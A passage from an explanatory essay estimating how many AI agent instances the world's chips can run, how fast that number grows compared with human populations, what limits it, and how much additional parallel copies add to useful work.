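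The shares are rough because developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI estimates them from electricity use, spending and similar evidence, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that this involves some guesswork. H100-equivalents also ignore memory, so a company with 10 percent of them may be able to run more or less than 10 percent of the agents, depending on how new its chips are.

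Still, the shares give an idea of what one developer could run. A company with 15 percent of the chips in Li's estimate, about OpenAI's share at the top of the range, could run 2 to 13 million frontier agents if it used half of its chips for inference and ran only those agents on that half. This fits Amodei's phrase "millions of instances", though the company would need chips from many data centres as well as the training cluster.

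### Who would pay for so many agents

Chips may be able to run more agents than customers will pay for. Li and Bye calculate that, at current prices, the fifth of the compute that serves paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If this revenue comes from the estimated 6 to 12 million Fable 5 agents, with the low and high ends of the two ranges matched, each agent costs customers about $440,000 a year, or $50 for every hour it runs.

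That is the low end of the $50 to $100 an hour that a human software engineer costs. An agent that did no more work per hour than an engineer would save its employer at most half the cost, before counting the cost of checking its results. The agent is a bargain if it works several times as fast, or if the job would otherwise have to wait until morning.

Leading developers' revenues have been growing fivefold a year. If that continues, they will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At $440,000 per agent, that would pay for 2.3 million agents, which would work as many hours as nearly 10 million full-time employees. The chips could run far more agents than that, so using them fully would require even faster revenue growth or lower prices.

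In *The plunging price of thought*, David Roodman and Luke Emberson, also of Epoch AI, find that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter for three years, or roughly thirteenfold a year. After a year at that rate, the same $1 trillion would pay for about 30 million agents as capable as the original 2.3 million. But customers often spend the savings on a better model instead, in which case the number of agents grows more slowly.

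AI providers process about 5 billion tokens per second worldwide, according to an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View that Epoch AI cites. If there are eight tokens of input for each token of output, models write about 560 million tokens per second, enough for about 16 million sessions running at 35 tokens per second. At the same ratio, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run 570 million sessions of Kimi K2.6 on short requests, far more than current use would require. If each request had 128,000 tokens of input, those chips could run only 14 million sessions.

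Some companies already use AI at the rate these forecasts assume for everyone. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Epoch AI converts this to around a million output tokens per employee per working day, which is equivalent to each employee having one AI session generating 35 tokens per second for eight hours.

### One million copies at 50 times human speed

A forecast of relatively few agents can also imply a very large amount of work if each agent thinks quickly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses human ability. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the hardware behind that scenario. It projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a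 person.

Dean began with the supply of chips and projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027, of which the leading company would use 15 to 20 percent. In the last quarter of that year, it would divide its compute as follows:

| Use | Share of the company's compute |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Generating training data | 22% |
| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 13% |
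| Running its own AI researchers | 6% |
| Monitoring the AIs | 4% |

The share for AI researchers stays small because their experiments need chips too. If the company gave them more compute to think with, it would have more ideas but less compute to test them. Together, the AI researchers and customers get 19 percent, close to the fifth that Li and Bye assume for paying customers alone.

Six percent of the company's compute is about a million H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of the projected world total. Dean assumes that a person thinks at 10 words per second, which is faster than Epoch AI's estimate, and that each copy thinks at 500. At those rates, one copy thinks as many words as 50 people, and a million copies think as many as 50 million people. Running 50 million copies at human speed would produce the same number of words.

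Li's method would count Dean's one million copies as a million agents, with the working hours of 4.2 million full-time employees. If the copies work around the clock at 50 times human speed, they match 210 million employees. Dean's one million differs from Li's 30 to 170 million mainly because only Dean counts speed, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Dean expected a much smaller workforce.

But the owner loses total output by running fewer copies at higher speed. Dean considers 1,000 of the specialised inference chips that the company might have in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a model with 10 trillion weights. With one set of weights per chip, each chip has room for 440 sessions, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the owner spreads each set of weights over ten chips and serves only ten sessions from it, the chips run 1,000 copies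 at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Dean assumes that the company would settle between these extremes.

Dean's quarterly figures also imply a total below the headline figure of 50 million human equivalents. The figures for the last quarter of 2027 are 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens per second. At three quarters of a word per token, each copy would think about 32 times as fast as a person, and together they would match about 19 million people.

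The hardware part of the forecast has been close so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold. Dean also expected the leading company to have an average of 1 million during 2025, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's total grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million over that year.

The rest depends on how capable and efficient the AI becomes, so evidence about chips can't confirm it. Dean describes how the company divides its compute as a best guess that assumes the rapid progress in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

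The count depends heavily on the efficiency assumption. Dean supposes that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027, while its ability rises from that of an average human researcher to far beyond any person's. If it still needed 10 trillion weights at the end of the year, the same chips could produce only about a fifth as many tokens, and the million fast copies would do the thinking of roughly 10 million people.

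## How fast AI numbers can grow beside human numbers

Chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of frontier agents. How that compares with a human population in later years depends on how fast the number of agents grows. It can grow because companies install more chips, newer chips each serve more instances, or better software does the same work with less computing.

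### More chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

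Quarterly chip sales correspond to births, and the total in existence corresponds to the population. That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate, and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. It grew faster in the earlier years because sales were large compared with the few chips already in existence. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

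Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as in early 2023, a gain of roughly 1.4-fold a year. If new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the amount each dollar buys grows 1.4-fold, spending has to grow about 1.8-fold a year.

### Chips that serve more instances

Growth in computing power alone understates growth in the number of agents that chips can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines chip sales with an index that counts memory and the connections between chips as well as computing power. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every 5.5 months. Per unit of computing power, the average chip could serve nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

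Part of that gain comes from replacing older chips with GB300s, which owners can do only once. In the agent test described earlier, a GB300 served about forty times as many agents as an H200. The average number of agents per chip therefore rises as GB300s replace older chips, but once nearly all chips are GB300s, further gains have to come from the next generation. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

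An earlier calculation by Epoch AI gives a lower rate. In it, the number of tokens the world's chips can generate grows 3.4-fold a year if the model and the length of each request stay fixed. The calculation assumes that computing power grows 3.4-fold a year and the speed of reading from memory 4.1-fold, so computing power limits growth in the long run.

### Software that needs less computing

Better software lets the same hardware run more AI instances, because each instance needs less computing power for the same ability. Similarly, the same fields could feed more people if each person needed less food.

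The usual measure is price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five tests, the price of a fixed score fell about 13-fold a year, with declines of 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

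The price of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins, and the computing needed for each answer falls more slowly than the price. Companies that sell at a loss to win customers also make AI look cheaper to run than it is. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

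### Combining the rates

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that models of a given ability become 10 times as efficient to run each year, and that the computing power available for inference grows 2.5-fold. Together, these estimates imply that the "AI population" grows 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.

They support the tenfold figure with prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and less than three years later a faster, better model cost about $0.04. They also argue from theory that doubling the effective computing used in training (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) very roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. Effective computing grows more than tenfold a year.

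The fall in price and the growth in total computing power overlap, because both come partly from a dollar buying more computing. Multiplying them counts that improvement twice. Multiplying the 13-fold fall in price by the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity, which gives about 60, double-counts even more, because both figures also include the better memory of new chips.

A safer method is to multiply the growth in spending by the fall in the cost of the work:

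*growth in instances at fixed ability = growth in spending × fall in cost per instance*

With spending up 1.8-fold and costs down tenfold, the AI population grows about 18-fold a year. With the newer estimate of a 13-fold fall in costs, it grows about 23-fold. Both results assume that prices track costs and that companies devote the same share of additional computing to inference as before. The correction lengthens the doubling time only slightly, from 2.6 months at 25-fold growth to 2.9 months at 18-fold.

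MacAskill and Moorhouse add that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, might raise the 25-fold figure to 75-fold. But many of these improvements use more computing on each task, which can make each instance more capable, so an owner can't count the whole gain as additional instances.

### Fixed ability and the frontier

All these efficiency figures are for a fixed level of ability, but customers often want the newest model. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5 had been the previous August, and its developer charged $4 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5, which was more capable, cost 7.5 times as much. A firm that switched to Kimi K2.6 could buy 7.5 times as many tokens for the same money, but it would be using an AI some months behind the best.

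The computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and larger models usually cost more to run. If each year's best model needed 4.6 times as much capacity per instance as the last, then even with the recent growth in agent capacity, developers could run only the same number of frontier instances each year, though each would be more capable.

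Unlike the human population, the AI population has two growth rates. The number of instances that match a particular past model's ability can grow more than tenfold a year, while the number running the current best model grows much more slowly, or not at all. A forecaster who applies the first rate to the newest model will predict too many copies.

### Doubling times side by side

The table uses the formula from the human case. A population that grows G-fold each year doubles in 0.693/ln(G) years.

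| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human numbers, most of the past 12,000 years | 0.04% | about 1,700 years | Zahid and colleagues |
| Five hunter-gatherer groups, average | 1.1% | about 62 years | Gurven and Davison |
| Tsimane, the fastest-growing human group in the sample | 3.8% | about 18 years | Gurven and Davison |
| Human research effort | about 4% | about 18 years | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
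| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Juniewicz and You |
| Total computing power, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | Li |
| Tokens the chips can write, same model | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | Li |
| AI population at fixed ability | 25-fold | 2.6 months | MacAskill and Moorhouse |

Even the slowest AI rate here is more than twenty times as fast as the fastest human one. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI's total cognitive labour grows over 500 times faster than humanity's. They compare yearly percentages. Growing 25-fold is an increase of 2,400 percent, which is some 500 to 600 times humanity's 4 or 5 percent. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80. Both calculations are correct, but the ratio of doubling times is the better guide to how long one population needs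 to catch up with another.

AI would need nine doublings to grow from the 7 million human-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 to the size of a human workforce of 3.6 billion. Those doublings would take about six and a half years at the growth rate of total computing power, about four years at the growth rate of agent capacity, and just under two years at 25-fold annual growth. This comparison covers only work the AI can do, but it shows why forecasters who agree on today's numbers can disagree by years about when AI labour will exceed human labour.

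The AI rates come from a few years of data, and in two cases from a single year, whereas human populations have grown at their rates for generations. In the 18 years that the Tsimane take to double, an AI population that doubled every 5.5 months would double 39 times and become more than 500 billion times as large. No supply of chips or electricity could support that, so the AI rates have to fall long before the Tsimane, the fastest-growing human group, have doubled once. The comparison is therefore useful for thinking about the next few years, but very little can be learned from it about the next fifty.

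### Production minus retirement

A human population grows by births minus deaths, and the people already alive produce the births. For AI, the hardware that sets the limit follows a different rule:

*chips next year = chips this year + production − retirement*

This formula doesn't include the number of instances. A million more sessions produce no chips unless someone uses the sessions' earnings or work to make some. Chip production depends on factories, power stations and investment, all of which people control.

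Chip retirement has little effect on total computing power while production grows quickly. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasts five years, only about 1 percent of all the computing power ever sold has been retired. If chips lasted three years, the retired share would be about 6 percent.

The retirement of old chips matters much more once growth stops. If factories kept producing at today's pace without expanding, the stock of chips would still rise for five years, to between four and five times its present size. After that, new chips would only replace old ones.

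If chip production stopped, total computing power would shrink slowly at first because most of the chips are new. About 40 percent would be gone after four years, and the remaining 60 percent would disappear during the fifth. Better software could slow the decline in AI numbers by running more instances on the remaining chips, but it could not keep the last chips from failing. An AI population can grow much faster than a human one, but without constant manufacturing it would also vanish much sooner. If people stopped having children, many of those alive today would still be alive in forty years.

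### Memory, packaging and electricity

An AI chip joins a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, to high-bandwidth memory through a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Chip designers could get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. But they already used nearly all the memory and packaging, so further growth requires new production lines for both.

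Manufacturers have been adding packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory quickly. Monthly packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024, from 13,000–16,000 wafers to 35,000–40,000, and about 1.9-fold in 2025, to 65,000–75,000. The market for high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Computing power can grow faster than packaging capacity as long as each new chip is more powerful than the last.

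A chip also takes about seven to ten months to make and put to use, roughly as long as a pregnancy. Manufacturers produce the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and the buyer then needs another three to six months to put it to use. However, the chip can run instances at full skill as soon as someone loads a model onto it.

Electricity is a slower-growing resource. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold. Better chips helped each gigawatt support about 1.8 times as much computing as two years before, but OpenAI still had to roughly triple its power supply every year.

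AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares with the consumption of New York state. If the figure is 20 gigawatts, total computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, and efficiency improves as it did at OpenAI, AI's electricity use would almost double every year. It would pass 500 gigawatts within five years, about what the United States uses on average today. Mantell and Stewart report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. If that continued, American power companies would have to build most of the additional supply.

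Money could become scarce before electricity does. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The five biggest builders of data centres (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their combined capital spending from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that by the third quarter of that year, this spending was on track to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. To keep expanding after that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and that depends on lenders and shareholders expecting AI to earn the money back.

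### More tokens for each task

Growth in token supply adds fewer AI workers if each task also uses more tokens. If chips produce 3.4 times as many tokens next year but each task takes twice as many, finished work rises only 1.7-fold. Longer sessions have an even larger effect. In the Kimi K2.6 calculation, lengthening the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cut total output 40-fold. At 3.4-fold annual growth, the industry would need three years of new chips to make up for that loss.

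Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than supply. Google and AI providers as a whole both processed about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. Some Apple engineers reportedly have an allowance of up to $300 of tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens of output per second. The Nvidia chips in its calculation could produce 6 billion tokens per second if each request had 25,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Demand from programmers alone might already exceed what those chips can supply for long sessions.

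These figures mix small and large models, and cheaper models create some of the demand, so they don't show exactly when a shortage would begin. A shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Anthropic has already lowered usage limits during busy hours. The number of instances could keep rising during a shortage, but mostly among cheaper models.

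### When another copy is worth running

Chips set a limit on how many copies can run, and earnings set a limit on how many are worth running. Robin Hanson, an economist, described this limit in his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First". An upload is a person whose brain someone has scanned and recreated in software. Once one skilled upload exists, copying it costs little, so employers can add workers without waiting for anyone to grow up. Each additional worker lowers the wage, and copying stops when one more copy earns only what it costs to run:

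*add copies while earnings of one more copy > its running cost*

The final number of AI copies depends much more on how many uses employers can find for additional workers than on how easy copying is. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware, and the first copies earn $50 an hour. If each doubling of the number of copies halves what an additional copy can earn, owners will stop adding copies at 25 times the starting number. If each doubling lowers earnings by only about 30 percent, they will stop at 625 times the starting number.

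Hanson compared the outcome with Malthus's theory that the human population grows until people earn just enough to live on. People could escape this by having fewer children while the economy grew. Uploads could not escape so easily, because a few willing to copy themselves for low pay could fill every vacancy, even if most refused. With language models, reluctance to copy is not an obstacle at all, because the owner decides how many instances to run and keeps what they earn.

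People who do the same work as a copy can't charge much more than the copy costs, so their wages fall too. Hanson modelled the transition in a 2001 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". At first, machines do only the jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, and they make human labour in other jobs more valuable, so wages rise. As machines take over most jobs, they can push wages down more than they raise them, and wages then fall as fast as the price of computers. People who own shares or land could still gain, because the economy grows much faster.

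Competition already pushes some AI prices down towards the cost of running the models. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models after paying to serve them, whereas Kimi K2.6, whose weights are public, sells close to cost. Any firm with suitable chips can offer Kimi K2.6, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run. OpenAI's margin means that more copies of its models would still be worth running if chips and customers were available.

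A shortage of chips shifts the gains to chip owners. If AI owners want to run more copies than the chips can support, they bid up the rent on chips until it takes most of what a copy earns. The copy still earns only enough to cover its running cost, but the higher rent has raised that cost. High rents then give manufacturers a reason to build more chip factories.

### Could AI work speed up its own growth?

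Human populations grow exponentially because people produce more people. AI could come closer to exponential growth if instances earned money to buy more chips or found ways to run on less computing power.

A simplified growth rate for an AI business that reinvests everything it earns is

*r = profit ÷ cost of hardware − share of hardware that wears out*

with all three measured over a year and profit meaning income after running costs. If the profit is half the cost of the hardware and a fifth of the hardware wears out, r is 0.3 and the business doubles its hardware every 2.3 years. To keep pace with the 2.6-fold growth in total computing power, r has to be about 0.96. Cheaper chips would contribute about 0.33 of that, so the yearly profit would still have to be about 80 percent of what the hardware cost.

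A version of this loop already exists, with people making the decisions. Customers pay Anthropic for Claude's work, and Anthropic pays for computing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But investors and the older businesses of companies such as Amazon and Google pay for much of the industry's expansion, so the current growth rate doesn't show how fast AI could grow on its own earnings.

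More money can't produce chips immediately. If one company's AIs earn enough to buy twice as many chips, but memory makers are already selling all they can make, the company takes chips from other buyers and the price goes up. Its AI population doubles, but the world total barely changes. That total grows only after manufacturers build new production lines and power companies supply more electricity.

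Efficiency research avoids that delay, because better software lets existing chips run more instances. Suppose a million AI researchers need six months to halve the computing each instance uses, so that the same chips can then run two million. Suppose also that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If each halving takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes four and a half months and the third takes under three and a half. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes more than thirteen. Growth speeds up only if the work required less than doubles each time.

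AI companies are using their models heavily for this kind of work. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, spending would grow 4,000-fold in a year. No company can add chips nearly that fast, so the growth can continue only while the agents use a small share of OpenAI's computing. Spending also measures how much the researchers use AI, and doubling that use may produce much less than twice the research.

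Results are harder to find than usage figures. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of ability, higher than expected from the trend since late 2024. Mantell and Stewart say AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but add that this score is just one data point.

Research on efficiency also needs chips for experiments, and those chips can't run more AI researchers at the same time. A given ability presumably also requires some minimum amount of computing, though nobody knows how far current models are from it. Once the easier savings are gone, the AI population can again grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. AI could help design better chips and plan factories, but construction crews would still have to build the factories, and governments would have to approve the sites and power lines. Robots might eventually do some of that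 work, but someone would have to manufacture them first.

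## What additional copies add to the work done

A million AI instances can do the work of a million people if there are a million separate jobs to give them. Translating a million letters meets this condition, because each letter can be translated independently. If all million instances are assigned the same letter, they produce a million similar translations, and the owner needs only one. How much an additional copy adds to the work done therefore depends on the task, even when a single instance already does the task well.

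### How the task limits the gain

When work divides into independent parts, N copies finish N times as much as one copy, until the parts run out. Many projects also contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. If a share s of the work must happen in order and the rest divides freely, N copies shorten the project by a factor of

*1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)*

Work that must be done in sequence limits how much additional copies can speed up a project, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a software project would take one instance 100 days, and a tenth of the work is sequential. Ten instances would finish it in 19 days, a hundred in about 11, and a million in just over 10.

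A search can also end with one success, after which the other searchers have nothing left to find. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of completing a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 copies and 99 percent with 500. Another 500 copies add less than one percentage point.

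In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a single new method called Muon cut the training time by 21 percent, according to the LessWrong post *an apple picking model for ai r and d*. Once one person had found Muon, everyone could use it, so finding it again would have added nothing.

### Returns to the number of researchers

Economists who study growth describe research with a formula that allows for duplicated effort. In the version that Charles Jones published in 1995,

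*new ideas per year = θ × N^λ × A^φ*

N is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers increases the output of new ideas. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles that output. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because some researchers unknowingly work on the same problem or race each other to the same result.

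The value of λ makes a large difference when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold:

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ideas per year | 32-fold | 251-fold |
| Average output per researcher, compared with before | 3% | 25% |
| Increase in researchers needed for 1,000 times the ideas | 1,000,000-fold | about 5,600-fold |

The value of λ also affects whether AI could speed up its own growth. In the earlier example, AI researchers halve the computing each instance needs in six months, then halve it again in four and a half, assuming λ is 1. If λ is 0.8, the second halving takes about 5.2 months, which is still faster than the first. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 6.4 months, so progress slows down.

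The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers working in parallel, not to how fast each one thinks. Suppose an owner gets the thousandfold increase by running 20 times as many researchers, each 50 times as fast. If nothing else delays them, output rises 224-fold with λ at 0.5 and about 550-fold with λ at 0.8. This is a reason to run fewer, faster copies, even though the chips then produce fewer tokens in total.

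Nobody has measured λ for AI copies. It could be higher than for people because a single owner can give every copy a different problem, whereas rival human laboratories often keep their plans secret and so repeat each other's work. It could be lower because copies of one model don't differ in education and experience as people do.

### Many attempts, with and without a way to check them

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for the finding that more attempts solve more problems. In it, a DeepSeek model tried to fix real software bugs, where automatic tests can show whether a fix works. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt per bug. With 250 attempts per bug, it fixed 56 percent at least once, compared with 43 percent for the best system of the time in a single attempt.

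Paying for 250 attempts at each bug instead of one raised the share of bugs fixed from 15.9 to 56 percent, a 3.5-fold increase. If every bug had had the same 15.9 percent chance of being fixed on each attempt, and the attempts had been independent, 20 attempts would have fixed about 97 percent of them. Because 44 percent remained unfixed after 250 attempts, the model's chance of fixing many of the bugs must have been close to zero.

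When no test can identify the right answer, a common method is to ask several copies the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose each copy is right 60 percent of the time and the copies err independently. A majority vote is then right 79 percent of the time with 15 copies and about 98 percent with 101. If all the copies make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60 percent of the time however many take part.

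Real models' errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and had them vote on the answers. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Adding more models that make the same mistakes would not have raised the score, but a reliable way to check the answers could have raised it to 98.4 percent.

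### Why copies repeat one another

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models in three datasets, covering 349, 71 and 20 models. For two of the datasets, it measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had described a direct link between the models.

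More accurate models also made more similar errors, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to catch by comparing answers. These were different models, most of them from different developers. Copies of one model share every weight, so their blind spots probably overlap even more. Copies don't always give the same answer, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random. This variation makes repeated attempts useful, but it changes how the model works through a problem more than the knowledge it can draw on.

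A contest in training image-recognition software illustrates duplicated research. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains from one small adjustment, making fewer passes through the training images. Every run of both models cut the number of passes from 10.5 to between 9.0 and 9.75. More runs would probably have found the same shortcut. Fable, a stronger model, made changes that neither of the others had managed.

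Researchers disagree about how far this sameness extends to open-ended work. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers even to requests with no single right answer. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked this example with several methods, including labeling what each response compared time to, and the results of every method contradicted the two-group description.

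Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original work compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a soup recipe. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real. Their most useful finding for an owner of many copies is that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Telling each copy to try a different approach takes almost no effort, but it can't supply an approach that none of the copies would recognise as promising.

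### When a team of agents beats one agent

Agents on a team can also divide a task and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this improves results. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others they debated each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total amount of computing.

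| Tasks | Success rate, single agent | Relative change, best kind of team | Relative change, worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

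On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. They did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, making an object requires a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and then spent much of its budget on messages about it.

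Coordination also took more work as teams grew. The number of turns rose roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, and one Google model did best with seven. They also found that teams tend to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of the tasks, though the office tasks are an exception. Mixing different models did not overcome this limit. On the web-search tasks, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than similar teams built only from the stronger model.

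These results don't settle what a million copies could do. The bug-fixing and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, and every trial had a small budget, averaging 4,800 tokens. Newer models may also coordinate better. More importantly, with a fixed budget, each added agent leaves less computing for the others. An owner with idle chips can add agents without taking computing from those already at work, so adding them is worthwhile if it brings some gain.

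In the 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the newcomers need teaching and everyone has more people to talk to. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, so total token use grew faster than the number of agents. A larger team might still be worth the extra tokens if it finished the application sooner or built one that worked better.

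Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a far larger team, of 10,000 autonomous agents, solved a hard problem about fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth flow they describe breaks down. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says that the work took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

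One person would need more than 2,000 working years to think through 130 billion tokens. The agents also seem to have worked mostly alone, since they sent only about one message for every 48,000 tokens (about 36,000 words). A team that communicates this little avoids much of the work of coordination.

The proof shows that an owner can turn a very large number of copies into a result within days. How much each copy contributed is unclear, because nobody has reported what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on the same problem. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", so the comparison would be expensive.

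### Two results from October 2026

OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 mathematics problems and in October 2026 published results in 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of the original list, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Forty-two percent of the 372 come with complete proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

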